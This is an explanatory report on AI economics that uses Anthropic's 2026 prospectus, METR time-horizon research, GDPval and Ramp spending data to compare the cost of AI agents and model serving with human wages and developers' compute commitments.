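Between July and September 2026, Anthropic earned $1.72 for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. The company made its accounts public on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. *Amendment No. 1*, filed a week later, added unaudited third-quarter results. These figures are the most detailed evidence so far on whether customers pay enough to cover the cost of the models they use.

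### Anthropic's accounts

The 2025 figures below come from two accounts of the October filing, Parekh (2026) in *AI* and Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Most of the other figures come from Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, which also covers the amendment.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.40 |
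| October to December 2025 | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $0.69 |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Some entries come from subtraction. For example, the compute figure for early 2026 is the first-half total minus the second-quarter figure. The first-half total, $8.945 billion, is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The late 2025 ratio is approximate, because Tully gives it as both 0.69 and 67 cents.

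Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation. Anthropic had spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under its multi-year contracts, and had taken $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. (The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge for the rising value of the company's convertible notes.)

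A modest premium on the short-term compute would be enough to explain the fall in the ratio. Suppose it cost 50 per cent more than the same compute under a long contract. At the long-contract price, Anthropic would have paid $3.3 billion instead of $5.0 billion, and the ratio would have been 2.07, almost the same as in the second quarter. The real premium could be higher or lower, and some of the second quarter's compute may have been short-term too.

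### What the ratio leaves out

The spending includes training and research as well as inference, as *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) and Sacra both point out, so the ratio is not a profit margin on serving customers.

The ratio of revenue to compute spending can therefore be well below 1 even when customers pay more than it costs to serve them. In 2025, Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion and its compute bill was about $7.3 billion, a ratio of 0.62. If more than $2.7 billion of that bill, or about 37 per cent, went to training and research, revenue covered the compute used to serve customers.

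The gross margin on inference is the share of revenue left after paying to serve customers. An investment memo by Galileo Research (2026) cites an estimate by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's margin rose from 38 per cent to over 70 per cent while its annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $44 billion. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with a margin that high. The company spent 48 per cent of its revenue on compute in the second quarter of 2026, so its margin would have been 52 per cent even if all of that compute had gone to serving customers. At a margin of 70 per cent, serving customers would have cost about $3.5 billion, leaving $2.1 billion of the quarter's compute spending for training and research.

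The economist Brad DeLong repeats several of SemiAnalysis's reasons for the rise. Newer chips produce 17 to 30 times as many tokens per second as the H100 and cost about 70 per cent more to own and run, so the cost per token would fall by a factor of 10 to 18. (An operator that rents its chips would save less, because renting a B200 costs over three times as much as renting an H100.) Agents mostly reread text already in the cache, which costs the operator little. Customers have also moved to more expensive models.

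These margins matter to an employer comparing the price of AI with wages, because Anthropic would eventually have to raise its prices if it sold inference below cost. In the second and third quarters of 2026, its customers as a group paid more than the cost of all its compute, including training. Some customers probably still cost more to serve than they pay, especially on flat-rate plans.

OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, so outsiders know much less about its finances. In late November, Parekh put its annualised revenue at about $70 billion, compared with $81 billion for Anthropic, and its compute commitments at about $750 billion. Galileo Research, citing confidential figures leaked to the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI doesn't expect to bring in more cash than it spends until after 2030. That forecast may be out of date, since Anthropic expected in the same figures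 to become profitable in 2028 or 2029 but made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI also has to pay for the chip time used by a very large free service, though it has begun to test advertising. Sacra puts ChatGPT's audience at over a billion people a week in August.

### How long a model has to earn back its training

A developer has only a short time to spread the cost of training a model over its uses. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026).

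If a model cost F to train, and customers buy q uses a month at price p, each of which costs c to serve, the model recovers its training cost after

months = F / (q × (p − c))

Suppose training cost $3 billion and customers buy 1.5 billion jobs a month at 60 cents each. The table uses SemiAnalysis's two margins and a third between them.

| Margin on each job | Earned per job | Jobs needed | Months needed |
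|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | $0.23 | 13.2 billion | 8.8 |
| 55% | $0.33 | 9.1 billion | 6.1 |
| 70% | $0.42 | 7.1 billion | 4.8 |

If a better model replaces this one after six months, the developer needs a margin of about 56 per cent to break even. Competition can quickly push the margin below that. At the 55 per cent margin, each job costs 27 cents to serve. If a rival forces the price down by a fifth, to 48 cents, the developer earns 21 cents a job and needs 9.5 months, or 57 per cent more customers, to recover the same $3 billion.

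The example is a little pessimistic, because an old model still earns some money after its successor arrives, and the successor can reuse some of its data and methods. But F should also include the cost of experiments that never led to a product.

According to leaked figures cited by Galileo Research, Anthropic and OpenAI would both be close to an operating profit without their training costs. This is some evidence that revenue from customers covers the cost of serving them, but if either company stopped training, most of its revenue would move to competitors' newer models within months. For a developer that wants to stay at the frontier, training therefore resembles an annual expense. In the same leaked projections, Anthropic's training costs peak at about $30 billion, while OpenAI's reach $121 billion in 2028. At a 70 per cent margin on inference, Anthropic would need about $43 billion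 in annual revenue to cover those costs, and OpenAI would need about $173 billion.

### Capacity reserved before the customers arrive

Inference is a variable cost for customers who pay by the token, but much of it is a fixed cost for developers, because they reserve chips years before they know how many customers they will have.

In its amended filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, about $447.5 billion in total before 2031, and almost all of the rest by 2045. Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion in the October version and found that 70 per cent of that amount was non-cancellable. However, Anthropic can cancel its agreement with SpaceX, under which it pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity until May 2029,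 according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less with it than it has committed to spend on compute. Its contracted future revenue was $13.8 billion at the end of September, less than it earned in that quarter alone. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that this mismatch could reduce the company's margins if demand slows.

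Suppose a developer reserves enough chips for 20 billion jobs a year at a fixed price of $10 billion, and sells each job for 60 cents. If the chips are fully used, each job costs 50 cents and the developer makes $2 billion. If customers buy only 12 billion jobs, each one costs 83 cents and the developer loses $2.8 billion, even though the model and chips are just as efficient. The developer breaks even at about 83 per cent of capacity. It can use spare chips for training, but training brings in no revenue until the next model is ready.

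Developers accept this risk partly because waiting is expensive too, as Anthropic's third-quarter bill for short-term compute shows. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity from Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure. Tully adds that in some cases Anthropic will now buy chips instead of renting them. That would make even more of the cost fixed.

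### Charging by the token and by the month

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79 per cent of its revenue, from customers who pay according to use. Subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion. Individual plans cost $20, $100 or $200 a month, and the more expensive plans allow more use. Some business customers pay both a subscription fee for each employee and token charges.

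When a model reasons at length, a customer who pays by the token pays for the extra reasoning, and the developer usually earns more from it. Under a flat subscription, the developer bears all of the extra cost.

The hour-long coding session from Anthropic's price list uses 50 cents' worth of tokens, so a $200 subscriber who runs 400 of these a month uses $200 worth at list price. The AI company isn't losing money yet, because serving the tokens costs less than the list price. If the margin on list prices is 70 per cent, a session costs 15 cents to serve, and the subscriber becomes unprofitable after about 1,330 sessions. At a 38 per cent margin, that happens after about 645. One person could hardly supervise the 30 or 60 sessions every working day needed to reach these totals, but a program that runs many agents at once could easily run that many.

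For this reason, a plan's value at token prices doesn't show how much the developer loses on it. SemiAnalysis tested how much customers can use each company's subscriptions before reaching the limits. Parekh reports that Anthropic's $200 plan, used with Opus 5.5, provided about five times as much usage, valued at token prices, as OpenAI's $200 plan used with GPT-6.1 Sol. This could mean that Anthropic loses more on its heaviest users, or that its token prices are further above its costs. Parekh says both companies are trimming these subsidies before their share offerings.

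Usage limits cap what a company spends on serving one subscriber, and they ration chips when there aren't enough. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, interprets the company's limits as a deliberate choice to keep compute for researchers. If so, serving a heavy subscriber costs Anthropic money and also uses chips that it would otherwise have used for research.

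According to the same summary, Anthropic's customers had been giving work that needed Opus to the cheaper Sonnet. When Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models with the release of Opus 4.5, customers' use of Opus rose far more than the lower price alone would have warranted. This suggests that the price elasticity of demand was above 1, though the model had also improved. Anthropic estimates that, more recently, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but growth in use more than made up for the loss.

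### Is the business paying for itself?

Anthropic's finances suggest that it earns more from running its models than it spends on running them. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. A business that sold each answer at a loss would have used up much more of its investors' money as it grew.

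Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, argues that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments, and could struggle if demand for products such as Claude Code is close to saturation. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter, down from 144 per cent in the second, and the company expects growth to slow further.

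By a rough calculation, Anthropic would need about $139 billion of annual revenue to cover its existing compute commitments and its other operating expenses, excluding donation charges. That is around 74 per cent more than the $80 billion annualised rate that Sacra estimates for the end of October. After the first 12 months, the commitments due before 2031 average about $116 billion a year, and the other expenses were running at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter. Keeping the third quarter's ratio of revenue to compute spending, 1.72, would take about $200 billion of annual revenue.

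If revenue instead stayed at $80 billion, the shortfall would be about $12 billion in the first year and $59 billion each year after that. Anthropic's $132 billion of cash and short-term investments would last until about late 2029, not counting money from the share offering. This assumes that payments are spread evenly and the company signs no more contracts, although Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute.

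The growth required is much slower than Anthropic's recent growth, so the commitments don't look reckless. But a competitor could take the customers Anthropic depends on. In May, Anthropic's models handled 57 per cent of the coding work of hundreds of engineers at Rippling, a software company, and OpenAI's handled 16 per cent. By October the positions had reversed, according to The Information's *Anthropic's Margin is OpenAI's Opportunity*, which attributes the switch to OpenAI's lower prices.

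A developer that has reserved too much capacity would rather sell spare chip time cheaply than leave it unsold. Weak demand could therefore lower employers' inference costs for a while, even if the developer never recovers what it spent.

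## Is AI cheaper than a person on long tasks?

An AI agent is usually much cheaper than a person on tasks it can complete reliably, but it can be far more expensive on tasks it usually fails. The cost ratio is the cost of having AI do a task divided by the cost of paying a person to do it. If a programmer would take two hours at $100 an hour and an agent would use $6 worth of tokens, the ratio is $6/$200, or 0.03. A ratio above 1 means the person is cheaper.

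Spending per AI task can rise because customers give agents larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. It can also rise because an agent uses more computing power on a task of the same size, which makes the agent more expensive relative to a person.

| | Time a person needs | Cost of a person | Cost of AI | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 hour | $100 | $3 | 0.03 |
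| A larger task | 8 hours | $800 | $24 | 0.03 |
| More computing on the same task | 1 hour | $100 | $24 | 0.24 |

The AI bill rises eightfold in both cases. AI keeps its full price advantage as tasks get larger, but that advantage shrinks when the agent uses more computing on the same task. Another eightfold increase in that computing would make the agent almost twice as expensive as the person.

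### Ord's estimate of hourly costs

Most of the evidence on how the ratio has changed comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. Each agent then tries the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

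ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × ln(h / t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length, in human working time, at which p is 50 per cent. Agents typically finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) whether the cost of an hour's worth of this work was going up. METR's total spending could not answer the question, because METR runs each model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes for much longer. Ord instead used a METR chart of the time horizon that each model reached at different budgets, and calculated

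hourly cost = budget per task / time horizon

The chart has logarithmic axes, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord found the line with the lowest hourly cost that touched the model's curve, and called the point of contact the "sweet spot". Past that point, the horizon grows more slowly than the budget. Ord also marked a "saturation point", where spending 10 per cent more lengthens the horizon by only 1 per cent.

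| | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 (start of plateau) |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

At $350 an hour, a 1.5-hour task costs $525 with o3, compared with $180 for the engineer, and o3 fails half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If that continued, practical use of agents would fall further behind METR's trend, because each new ability would at first be too expensive to use.

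The chart covered only a few models, and its costs for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates based on o1's prices. Ord suspected that those models' true costs were several times lower and warned against relying on the comparison with human pay. This uncertainty also weakens the evidence for the trend, since o3 and GPT-5 account for much of it.

### Why a reanalysis found no rise

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's public data reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated the cost of each run from the number of tokens and the prices on OpenRouter, then divided that by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For each model, it used successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's time horizon. The median ratio for the leading models was about 3 per cent, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Among the tasks that the models completed, longer ones did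 not have higher ratios either.

The reanalysis also tested how much progress depended on generous budgets. It defined an affordable time horizon as the longest task for which

P(success) × P(cost is under the cap, given success) ≥ 50%

The caps ranged from 1/4 to 1/32 of the human cost. The lowest allowed $3.75 for each hour of work by an engineer who earns $120 an hour. The affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months under every cap. The strictest caps excluded some models, but enough others stayed within them for the horizon to keep growing at about the same rate.

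The two analyses disagree mainly because Ord's method divides the budget for longer tasks by the length of shorter ones. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but its time horizon reached that range only with a budget of over $10 per task. METR fits the horizon to results on tasks of every length, and much of the benefit of a larger budget comes from extra successes on tasks of four hours or more, which raise the fitted horizon. Ord's calculation in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. According to the reanalysis, this overstates the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

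The reanalysis is better evidence of what an employer would pay, since it compares the agent's cost with a person's on the same task. But its 3 per cent figure is probably too low for a whole workload, because it leaves out failed runs and agents may succeed mostly on the tasks that need the fewest tokens. Including failures raised the ratios for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are also expensive, but made little difference for most other models, and the ratios still showed no upward trend. Ord's figures are more useful for choosing a spending limit, because an employer who wants the full time horizon that METR reports must be willing to pay for the occasional expensive run.

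### The cost of failed attempts

An employer who needs a finished task also pays for the attempts that fail. In a simple model that Ord proposed in 2025, an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, so its success rate halves with every h hours of task length:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

If an attempt costs k dollars for each hour a person would need, and a failed attempt doesn't affect the next one, then

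expected cost per success = k × t × 2^(t/h)

Dividing by the cost of a person at w dollars an hour gives

cost ratio = (k / w) × 2^(t/h)

The table uses w = $100 and k = $5, which is a little above $3.60 (3 per cent of $120). The title of Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a similar figure for an AI engineer, "<$6 an hour", though an agent may do several hours of human work in an hour. The table compares h = 4 hours with h = 27 hours, the longest horizon for a public model in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

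| Task length | Person | Agent, h = 4 | Agent, h = 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $6 | $5 |
| 8 hours | $800 | $160 | $49 |
| 16 hours | $1,600 | $1,280 | $121 |
| 24 hours | $2,400 | $7,680 | $222 |
| 40 hours | $4,000 | $204,800 | $559 |

An agent with a 4-hour horizon is much cheaper than a person on an 8-hour task, but it costs over three times as much as the person on a 24-hour task because it needs an average of 64 attempts to succeed. An agent with a 27-hour horizon needs fewer than two attempts on average for the same 24-hour task.

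The agent and the person cost the same when

t = h × log₂(w / k)

which is about 17 hours for the shorter horizon and 117 hours for the longer one. Cheaper tokens move this point surprisingly little. If k fell tenfold, the agent with a 4-hour horizon would break even at 31 hours instead of 17. If its horizon grew tenfold instead, it would break even at 173 hours. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold a year.

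The halving rule may underestimate how often agents succeed at very long tasks. METR's logistic curve also gives a 50 per cent success rate at the horizon, but it falls more slowly on longer tasks. If β is 1, an agent with a 4-hour horizon completes a 24-hour task one time in 7, compared with one time in 64 under the halving rule. The expected cost under the logistic curve is $840, about a third of what the person would charge. Agents rarely succeed at tasks six times as long as their horizon, so there is little data to show which curve is right.

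The model can also be too optimistic, because k may rise with task length as the agent rereads a growing history.

### Paying someone to check

Someone also has to find out whether each attempt succeeded. If checking costs r, then

expected cost per success = (k × t + r) × 2^(t/h)

Suppose a person takes 15 per cent as long to check a task as to do it. For the 24-hour task, r, the cost of checking one attempt, is then $360. With the 27-hour horizon, the expected cost of that task rises from $222 to $889, three-quarters of which is the checker's pay. For the 8-hour task with the 4-hour horizon, the expected cost rises from $160 to $640, so most of the saving disappears. Automatic tests can make checking much cheaper, which is one reason programming suits agents well.

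The employer can also limit the loss by letting the agent try once and giving the task to a person if it fails. This saves money if

P(success) > (k × t + r) / (w × t)

With these numbers, trying the agent first saves money only if its success rate is above 20 per cent. For a 24-hour task and a 4-hour horizon, trying the agent once and using a person if it fails costs about $2,843 on average, compared with $2,400 for the person alone. Both are far less than the $30,720 it would cost to keep trying and checking until the agent succeeded.

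OpenAI made similar calculations for GDPval, a test it released in September 2025 with tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compared the models' work with that of other professionals, without knowing which was which. An expert took an average of 6.7 hours to do a task, worth $361, and 1.8 hours to review a model's attempt, worth $86. OpenAI's estimates for GPT-5, whose work was at least as good as the expert's 39 per cent of the time, depended heavily on what it included:

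| What the comparison includes | Expert's cost divided by AI cost |
|---|---|
| Tokens only | 474 |
| Tokens and review, with retries until an attempt passes | 1.63 |
| Tokens and review, with the expert taking over after one failure | 1.18 |

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts on 70.9 per cent of tasks. At that rate and with the same costs, using the model with retries would cut costs nearly threefold. Even a model that never failed could cut them at most about fourfold if expert checking still cost $86 per task. Employers could check a model less thoroughly if they trusted it, so further savings depend partly on how they come to trust it.

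GDPval tasks come with full instructions and the files needed, while an employee often has to find out what the manager wants. The cost estimates also assume that the reviewer catches every bad attempt, but a mistake that reaches a client could cost far more than the saved hours are worth.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, uses larger jobs. Its 240 projects come from freelance work in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. On average, a project took a freelancer about 29 hours and paid about $630. In the first results, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By the rule for a single attempt, trying the agent on an average project would have paid off only if the attempt and the check together cost less than about $16. Agents have improved greatly since then. At a 25 per cent success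 rate, the limit would be about $158.

The index also estimates how much cheaper the whole set of projects would be if the client used AI wherever its work is acceptable. That estimate leaves out the time the client spends rejecting bad work. The index excludes projects that require much discussion with a client, on which an agent might do worse.

### Does trying again help?

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, and METR's data contradict this. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, the effect of retrying looks like this:

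| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed if attempts are independent | Tasks completed with METR's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 63% |
| 5 | 97% | 66% |

After one failure, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 17 per cent, because the task is probably one that the agent can't do. That is below the 20 per cent needed to justify an attempt in the earlier example, so the employer should give the task to a person. The expected cost per success is therefore misleading for any task that the agent would fail however many times it tried.

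METR (2026) offers a similar explanation for why running an agent twice may not double the gain on an optimisation problem. It compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent quickly picks the ones it can reach, and a second run finds few that the first one missed. People can reach more of the tree, so they become the better investment once the budget is large enough. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement.

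METR measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that a person needs about 16 hours for each 1 per cent improvement, which costs about $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then ran six agents. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* puts their budgets at up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent, and the longest expenditure horizon was about $3,300. By comparison, people had put an estimated $250,000 worth of work into the contest.

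Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, so free inference would have cut the cost of those runs by no more than about 30 per cent. METR thinks that its setup ran too many experiments, but that a more economical one would not have changed the expenditure horizons much. METR did not test the newer models Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which may do considerably better.

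Splitting a task can help more than retrying it. Suppose the employer divides a 24-hour task into twelve 2-hour pieces and checks each one before the agent continues. With a 4-hour horizon, independent retries and the same 15 per cent for checking, the expected cost is $679, less than a third of the person's $2,400. The calculation leaves out the work of dividing the task and fitting the pieces together. METR chose tasks that don't split easily, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem, so its horizons are most relevant to work an employer can't divide this way.

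### How much do the time horizons tell an employer?

Kinniment and colleagues measured the 27-hour horizon on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed them because measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its previous tasks. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same were true of the newer tasks, an estimated horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The expected cost of the 24-hour task, before the cost of checking, would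 then be between $157 and $495, still much cheaper than paying a person $2,400.

The same proportional increase in task length also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of task length, so this result gives no particular reason to discount the more recent doublings.

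A larger uncertainty is whether the horizons apply to ordinary work. METR's human times come from people who were new to each task, as a freelancer or recent hire would be. If an employee who knows the code could do an "8-hour" task in 3 hours, the human cost would be $300 instead of $800, and the ratio of AI cost to human cost would be 2.7 times as high. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

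*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on a general capability index into time horizons. If a 27-hour horizon shrank by a factor of 33, to about 49 minutes, the break-even point in the model would fall from 117 hours to 3.5 hours.

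In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) also found a gap between test scores and useful work. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. The models' work might still have been useful to someone willing to finish it.

In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 while they spent eight hours making a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. At $100 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $360, so Fable 5 would be the better choice unless it cost at least $360 more to run than Opus 4.6. This was a small pilot with a single task, and it didn't test anyone working without AI.

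## What have employers found when comparing AI bills with wages?

Most employers spend far less on AI than on wages. Among customers of Ramp, an American corporate card and bill payment company, the median firm that paid for AI in October 2026 spent $16.32 per employee that month. That buys about ten minutes of a programmer's time at $100 an hour. But a small group of firms spent more than $10,000 per employee, and a few say their computing costs more than their staff.

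### What firms spend

Ramp publishes a monthly AI Index based on payments by more than 85,000 American businesses. Ramp adds up what each firm pays for AI subscriptions, for tokens and for access to models from the firm's own software, then divides the total by the number of employees. The table starts with figures from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, published in June, and ends with figures from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). The figures for the top groups are group medians.

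| Month in 2026 | Top 1% of firms | Top 10% of firms | Median firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| June report | $7,449 | $611 | $11.38 |
| July | $7,976 | $650 | $11.95 |
| August | $8,568 | $740 | $14.74 |
| September | $9,568 | $813 | $15.70 |
| October | $10,200 | $801 | $16.32 |

The figures for the top 1 per cent come from a small number of firms, and Ramp often revises them. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* first put August spending at $7,205, a fall of 9.7 per cent, and discussed why spending might be weakening. Ramp later revised the August figure to above July's.

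In June, Ramp noted that even the top 1 per cent spent less than half of an engineer's typical monthly salary. Huxiu's *硅谷大厂，员工人均月花5万养AI* (2026), a Chinese article about the index, gives that salary as about $16,000. October's figure of $10,200 per employee is 64 per cent of that salary. Spending per engineer is probably higher, because engineering teams account for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. If half of a firm's employees were engineers and they accounted for 72 per cent of its AI spending, $10,200 per employee would amount to about $14,700 per engineer each month.

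Some of this money goes to serving customers rather than helping employees. A start-up that builds its product on Claude pays for the tokens its customers use, and the index presumably divides that bill among the start-up's few employees.

Ramp's customers are also more likely than other firms to pay for AI. TechInformed reports that 56 per cent of them paid for it in July, while 22 per cent of businesses in a Census Bureau survey said they used it. However, a separate survey of executives suggests similar spending at a typical firm. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) covers all AI costs, including hardware, training and technical support. The average was $2,068 per employee for 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025, but more than half of the firms expected to spend no more than $200, or about $17 a month. The top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800.

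### Bills larger than pay or budget

In the best-known case of computing costing more than staff, Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice-president of applied deep learning, as saying that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". PC Gamer's *Nvidia's VP of deep learning says AI workers are already* points out that he could have meant total costs or costs per worker.

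It is also unclear what the computing was for. A deep learning team needs chips to train and test models even if it never uses an AI agent. For AI developers and chip makers, computing is a raw material, as steel is for a carmaker, so spending more on it than on wages does not show that AI is more expensive than human workers.

These companies also have commercial reasons to encourage heavy use. In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, proposed giving engineers tokens worth about half their base salary, according to Landymore's *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (2026).

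Mercor, a start-up that supplies human experts to companies training AI models, is a closer comparison. Its chief executive said the tokens for its internal agents cost more than its employees, Huxiu reports. Those agents presumably do the company's own work, but the comparison doesn't show how many people Mercor would have needed to do it instead.

Uber is more like an ordinary employer, though it has many software engineers. Its use of AI coding tools, particularly Claude Code, used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months. Bratton (2026), in *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*, quotes its technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, as saying he was "back to the drawing board". Fortune (2026) reports that Uber had encouraged use with an internal leaderboard ranking teams by their AI use. Its operating chief, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the extra use with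 more useful features for customers.

Uber underestimated how much its engineers would use AI coding tools, but that doesn't mean the tools cost more than the engineers. The company later limited spending to $1,500 a month per employee on each tool, about 9 per cent of a $16,000 monthly salary.

### How much more output would justify the bill?

At most firms, AI spending seems to come on top of wages. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that only 6.3 per cent of businesses' weekly token use fell on a Sunday in the third quarter of 2026, down from 9.8 per cent in late 2025. If agents worked around the clock, the share would be about 14 per cent. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. (Daily totals can't show whether agents work through weekday nights.)

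Suppose a team has a payroll of W and an AI bill of A, and AI raises its output from Y₀ to Y₁. The cost of each unit of output falls if

Y₁ / Y₀ > 1 + A / W

An AI bill as large as the payroll pays for itself if output more than doubles and the extra output is worth as much as the rest. For a bill of 5 per cent of payroll, a 5 per cent increase is enough.

The formula doesn't apply to work that a firm wouldn't have paid people to do. For example, a firm might have agents test 50 versions of a design when it would have paid a person to test only two. The other 48 tests save no wages, so the firm has to compare their cost with the value of what it learns from them.

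A large bill can also include a lot of waste, especially if employees compete to use the most tokens. Landymore reports that some heavy users ran up more than $150,000 in a month. But high use isn't always wasteful. According to Huxiu, the research head of Jellyfish, which makes software for engineering managers, said the heaviest users were about twice as productive as light users but consumed ten times as many tokens. If a light user costs $200 a month in tokens and a heavy user $2,000, the extra $1,800 buys as much output as a second engineer paid $16,000 a month. This assumes the tokens caused the difference, but the best engineers may simply use AI more.

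*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured spending and output at one software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes). The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

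Spending on Claude Code rose much faster, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The tool's cost per pull request rose from about $1.60 to $19. Even so, $856 is only about 5 per cent of a monthly salary of $16,000. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI raised output by 46 per cent, with the rest of the doubling due to other changes at the company. On that estimate, each additional pull request cost about $61 in tokens. Without AI, a developer on that salary would have written about 30 pull requests a month, at roughly $530 each in pay.

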